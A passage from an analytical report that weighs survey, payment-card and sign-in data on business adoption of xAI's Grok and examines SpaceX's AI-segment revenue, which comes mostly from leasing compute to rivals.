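Good confirmation would be a customer's own statement of which product it bought, how many people use it and whether it pays the normal price. Shift4 has provided part of this. Supermicro and ServiceTitan are also publicly traded, so analysts could ask their executives about Grok on an earnings call, where a false answer can have legal consequences. A quotation in xAI's marketing would be weaker evidence, because xAI chooses which customers to quote.

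A renewal would be stronger evidence still, particularly from a company that has no ties to Musk and had tried a rival. The federal government will provide such a test when the 42-cent offer expires in March 2027. Agencies that rely on Grok will then have a reason to pay a proper price for it, and their contracts should appear in public records. The next federal inventory would cover a full year in which agencies could have used Grok, and would show whether it has moved beyond three projects.

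## How widely do businesses use Grok, and what does it earn?

In October 2026, 6.3 percent of the American businesses in Ramp's large set of payment records paid xAI, compared with 44.8 percent that paid Anthropic and 40.6 percent that paid OpenAI, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). Kharazian is the lead economist at Ramp, which provides company cards and software for paying bills, so its records show which AI suppliers its customers pay. The 6.3 percent includes businesses that bought any xAI product, not just Grok Business, and xAI hasn't published a count of Grok Business customers.

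### Surveys and payments

The other figures predate Grok 4.5, which came out in July. In March 2026 Enterprise Technology Research (ETR) asked around 500 people about AI in their companies. Seven percent said their company was using Grok and planned to keep using it, up from 4 percent a year earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *'OpenAI Is Coke, Grok Is RC Cola'*. Claude's share rose from 21 to 48 percent over the same year, and Gemini's from 27 to 40 percent.

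ETR described Grok as "barely growing" inside large organisations, even though its share had nearly doubled. But 7 percent of 500 people is only about 35, so sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from roughly 5 to 9 percent.

Recon Analytics surveyed more than 260,000 American consumers and workers who use AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 0.174 percent of them said they paid for Grok, compared with more than 6 percent for ChatGPT. Grok's figure had hardly changed in a year. *Top analyst* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported in June that Ramp's figure for xAI was then 3 percent of businesses.

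| Measure | Sample | What counts | Grok or xAI | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETR, March 2026 | About 500 people answering for their companies | Using it and planning to keep it | 7% | Claude 48%, Gemini 40% |
| Recon Analytics, second quarter of 2026 | More than 260,000 Americans who use AI | Paying for it | 0.174% | ChatGPT more than 6% |
| Ramp, as given by Osmonbekov in June 2026 | US businesses that pay through Ramp | A payment during the month | 3% | Anthropic and OpenAI both 40% |
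| Ramp, as given by Kharazian for October 2026 | US businesses that pay through Ramp | A payment during the month | 6.3% | Anthropic 44.8%, OpenAI 40.6% |

### Why the figures differ

Recon's figure is much lower than the others mainly because Recon counted people instead of companies. If two of a firm's 1,000 employees have Grok seats, ETR and Ramp would both count the firm as a user, although only 0.2 percent of its staff have the product. Recon may also have missed some seats, because employees whose companies pay for Grok could truthfully say they don't pay for it.

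ETR's figure depends on what each respondent knows about their whole company. A manager may answer yes because one team is testing Grok, or no because she doesn't know about the test. The figure includes companies that use Grok for free and plan to continue, but excludes those that pay for it and have decided to drop it.

Ramp's measure is stricter because it requires payment, but it doesn't track use. Ramp counts a business as an adopter if it sees the business make any payment for an AI product during the month (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). It can miss free tools and purchases made outside Ramp, and staff may never open what the company has paid for. A firm with one $30 seat counts the same as a firm with a multimillion-dollar contract.

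The two methods can produce very different figures, as they did for Gemini. ETR put it at 40 percent in March, but Ramp (2025) put paid use of Google's models at only about 4 percent a few months earlier. Ramp acknowledged that it was probably missing many businesses that got Gemini free with Google Workspace. It could also undercount Grok if employees use it through X or another supplier's coding tool, though probably by less.

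Ramp's customers also buy more AI than American businesses in general. Of the more than 85,000 businesses in its index, 55.9 percent paid for AI in September. As of early May, 19.8 percent of businesses in a nationally representative US Census Bureau survey had used AI in the previous two weeks. Ramp (2025) argues that the government survey misses some use, and the index measures payment while the survey measures use. But if xAI's 6.3 percent share shrank in the same proportion, it would be about 2 percent of American businesses.

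Ramp's sample probably understates the use of Grok in one respect. The banks that reportedly agreed to spend tens of millions of dollars on Grok are unlikely to have paid with a Ramp card, and federal agencies buy through the government's own system. Ramp also covers only the United States.

Sign-in records should be closer to actual use. Okta, which runs login systems for employers, analysed data from more than 20,000 organisations up to June 2026. Among products built around AI from the start, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor (which SpaceX didn't yet own) had added the most new accounts. But Okta's method suits Grok badly because it relies on single sign-on, which xAI offered only with Enterprise at the time. Firms could have used Grok Business heavily without appearing in the data.

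Figures for the public are even less helpful, because business customers use the same app and website and can't be counted separately. Downloads of Grok's app passed 20 million in January, during the image scandal, and had fallen to about 8.3 million by April. Lange (2026) reports in *SpaceX Built an AI Business. Its Best Customers Are Grok's Competitors* that Grok ranked fifth of seven major assistants by website visits in May.

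### Ramp's other figure

Ramp's supplier profile of xAI gives a higher figure, with 8 percent of organisations using xAI in November 2025, before Grok Business existed. A reader comparing this with the 3 percent from June 2026 might conclude that xAI lost most of its customers in the months after the launch.

The 8 percent is a share of organisations that have a generative AI supplier, while the 3 percent is a share of all businesses in Ramp's index, including those that buy no AI. In October, 56.8 percent of businesses in the index paid for AI. If the share was similar in June, xAI's 3 percent was equivalent to about 5 percent of the businesses that paid for AI.

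That explains only part of the difference. The rest is probably because Ramp based the profile on records from its procurement and renewals service, and companies that manage their software contracts this way may buy from more suppliers than a small firm with a company card does. The two series therefore can't form one timeline. The 8 percent can be roughly compared with xAI's share of AI-buying businesses in the October index, which was about 11 percent.

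### The jump in October

xAI's share in the index rose from 0.6 to 1.5 percent in July 2025, was 3 percent by June 2026 and reached 4.1 percent in September. It then gained 2.2 percentage points in a single month, or nearly 1,900 more paying customers in a sample of 85,000 businesses.

Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* put Anthropic at 43.8 percent and OpenAI at 39.8 percent in August. Over the next two months, Anthropic gained one percentage point and OpenAI gained 0.8, which together is less than xAI gained in October alone.

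Companies had new reasons to start paying, including Grok Bot, Grok 4.7 and The X Subscription. Kharazian credits xAI's coding tools and Grok Bot, which he compares to Anthropic's Claude Code and Claude Cowork, but he doesn't mention the workplace chatbot.

He also doesn't say whether a payment to Cursor counts as a payment to xAI. The X Subscription puts Grok and Cursor on one bill, so a new team that wanted only Cursor would have paid Cursor in September but might have paid xAI in October. Some of the jump could therefore come from customers who would previously have been counted as Cursor's. Ramp could check whether its count for Cursor fell as xAI's rose.

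Most customers have probably added Grok to the AI they already had. The October shares of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI add up to 91.7 percent, but only 56.8 percent of businesses paid for any AI, so many must pay at least two suppliers. Okta also found that most of its customers use more than one AI platform. A company that adds five Grok seats while keeping 200 Claude seats raises xAI's share as much as one that switches completely to Grok.

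Kharazian expects xAI to join OpenAI and Anthropic in a three-way race, and describes it as the fastest-growing software company in Ramp's data. In June, Evan Bailyn of the research firm First Page Sage had told Osmonbekov that he didn't expect Grok to become a front-runner among businesses. The October figures give Kharazian's view some support, but they cover only one month, and Anthropic still had seven times as many paying businesses. Fast growth is also easier from a low base, and in April Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that xAI was "the smallest of the AI companies".

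Ramp's spending data suggests that chat seats for office staff are a small part of the market. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department, and customer service for 13.3 percent. Everyone else, including the lawyers, accountants and salespeople who might use Grok to search documents, accounted for less than 15 percent. The median business spent $16.32 per employee on AI that month, about half the price of one Grok seat. The top 1 percent of businesses spent a median of $10,200 per employee, and by Ramp's count such businesses provide 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, so the number of customers is a poor guide to what a supplier earns.

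### What SpaceX reported for 2025

SpaceX does not report revenue separately for Grok Business or Grok Enterprise. It includes them in an AI segment with consumer Grok, the API, X's advertising and subscriptions, and the computing power it rents out. Since August the segment has also included Cursor.

In its May 2026 prospectus, SpaceX reported that the segment had $3.2 billion in revenue and a $6.4 billion operating loss in 2025. Social Media Today points out that X's advertising alone had brought in more revenue in 2022, at $4.4 billion. The business plans can have added very little to the 2025 figures, because xAI sold them for only the last two days of the year.

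Grok Business and Grok Enterprise had their first full quarter on sale in the first quarter of 2026. The segment's revenue that quarter was $818 million, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026), barely above the 2025 average of $800 million a quarter. Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that the segment lost $2.5 billion. Any revenue from the new plans was too small to stand out, though a weak quarter for advertising could have hidden some of it.

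In its prospectus, SpaceX reported that revenue from X and Grok subscriptions rose by $365 million from 2024 to 2025. *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026) lists the $365 million among the causes of the rise in revenue but also calls it "X and Grok subscription revenue", which could be misread as the total for the year.

A rough calculation also suggests that the $365 million was an increase. X and xAI had about 6.3 million paying subscribers, 4.4 million of them to X's Premium plans and the rest to versions of SuperGrok. A total of $365 million would average less than $5 a month each, when SuperGrok cost $30. Many subscribers joined during the year or had cheaper plans, but the true total was almost certainly higher. Either way, the figure combines revenue from X and Grok and doesn't show what companies paid.

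SpaceX told investors that AI applications for businesses were a $22.7 trillion opportunity, most of the $28.5 trillion it claimed for the whole company. But it gave no separate figures for Grok subscriptions or API revenue, as the newsletter The Innovation Attorney noted. Keith Snyder, an analyst who spoke to Osmonbekov, assumed "almost comical growth for AI" and still arrived at a valuation below SpaceX's market value of $2 trillion.

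### Rent from Grok's rivals

The segment's revenue tripled to $2.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, largely because SpaceX began renting computing power to Grok's competitors. In early May, Anthropic agreed to rent all the capacity at Colossus 1, a data centre near Memphis that SpaceX had used for its own AI. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* puts the deal at $15 billion a year until May 2029. Google also rents capacity from SpaceX.

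Second-quarter figures in Lange suggest that the business plans earned at most roughly $600 million. Advertising brought in $367 million, and what SpaceX calls AI solutions and infrastructure brought in the other $2.194 billion. The first phase of the computing contracts added $1.6 billion of that. The remaining $600 million or so came from everything else, including X subscriptions, personal Grok subscriptions, data licences, the API and the business plans. Since that includes revenue from millions of individual subscribers, the business plans probably earned far less.

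In the third quarter, the segment's revenue tripled again to $7.56 billion. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) lists the main sources as the computing leases, Cursor, Grok and X. SpaceX owned Cursor for only about half the quarter. Anthropic's rent is $1.25 billion a month, so if it paid the full rate all quarter, it provided $3.75 billion, about half the segment's revenue.

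SpaceX's soaring AI revenue therefore comes mostly from data centres. A year earlier the segment had taken in $813 million, and no plausible growth in Grok seats could account for the difference. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) adds that SpaceX didn't identify its customers' industries or say how much of the money came from outside the technology business, which would include banks, law firms and retailers buying Grok.

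Profit also improved. SpaceX had operating income of $2.79 billion in the third quarter, and $2.37 billion of it came from the segment that includes Starlink. That leaves about $420 million for AI and rockets together. The AI segment lost $1.3 billion in the second quarter, so it probably came close to breaking even or made a profit in the third.

Operating income understates the AI segment's current spending because it counts the cost of computers gradually, as they lose value, instead of when SpaceX pays for them. The segment spent $16.44 billion on computers, buildings and other long-lasting assets in the third quarter, more than twice its revenue.

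The leases are partly reassuring for a company considering Grok. They give SpaceX a large income that doesn't depend on selling chatbots, so it can afford to keep improving Grok even if few businesses buy it. But that income also makes Grok less important to SpaceX. Musk has said he expects to use perhaps 10 percent of SpaceX's computing power to train Grok. SpaceX also benefits when its tenants do well, even when a company chooses Claude over Grok, because that revenue helps Anthropic pay for its lease.

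Lange warns that Google, which has its own data centres, and Anthropic could stop leasing from SpaceX once they have built enough capacity of their own. SpaceX would then need other customers for many expensive chips, and Grok would have to earn much more than it has so far.

### How many seats would make a difference?

A seat at $30 a month brings in $90 a quarter, so xAI would need 840,000 seats to earn $75.6 million, which was 1 percent of the AI segment's third-quarter revenue. That would take 42,000 firms with 20 seats each.

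The calculation is only a guide to scale, because it leaves out larger seats, Enterprise contracts and custom work.

Ramp's data allows another rough estimate. About 5,400 businesses in its index paid xAI in October. If each had 20 seats at $30, they would have about 107,000 seats in total and pay $9.6 million a quarter, or 0.13 percent of the segment's revenue. Ramp's data covers only a fraction of xAI's possible customers, so the real total could be several times higher. But many of the 5,400 may have bought the API, Grok Bot or a single subscription.

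xAI would have to sell almost 42 million seats to match the rent Anthropic pays alone. That is about 22 times the number of people who had personal SuperGrok subscriptions when SpaceX filed its prospectus.

Grok Business could therefore do very well or very badly without visibly affecting SpaceX's results. An extra 100,000 seats would add about $9 million a quarter, which is less than Anthropic's rent for six hours. Selling that many would still be a major success for a sales team that had just over a dozen people at the end of 2025.
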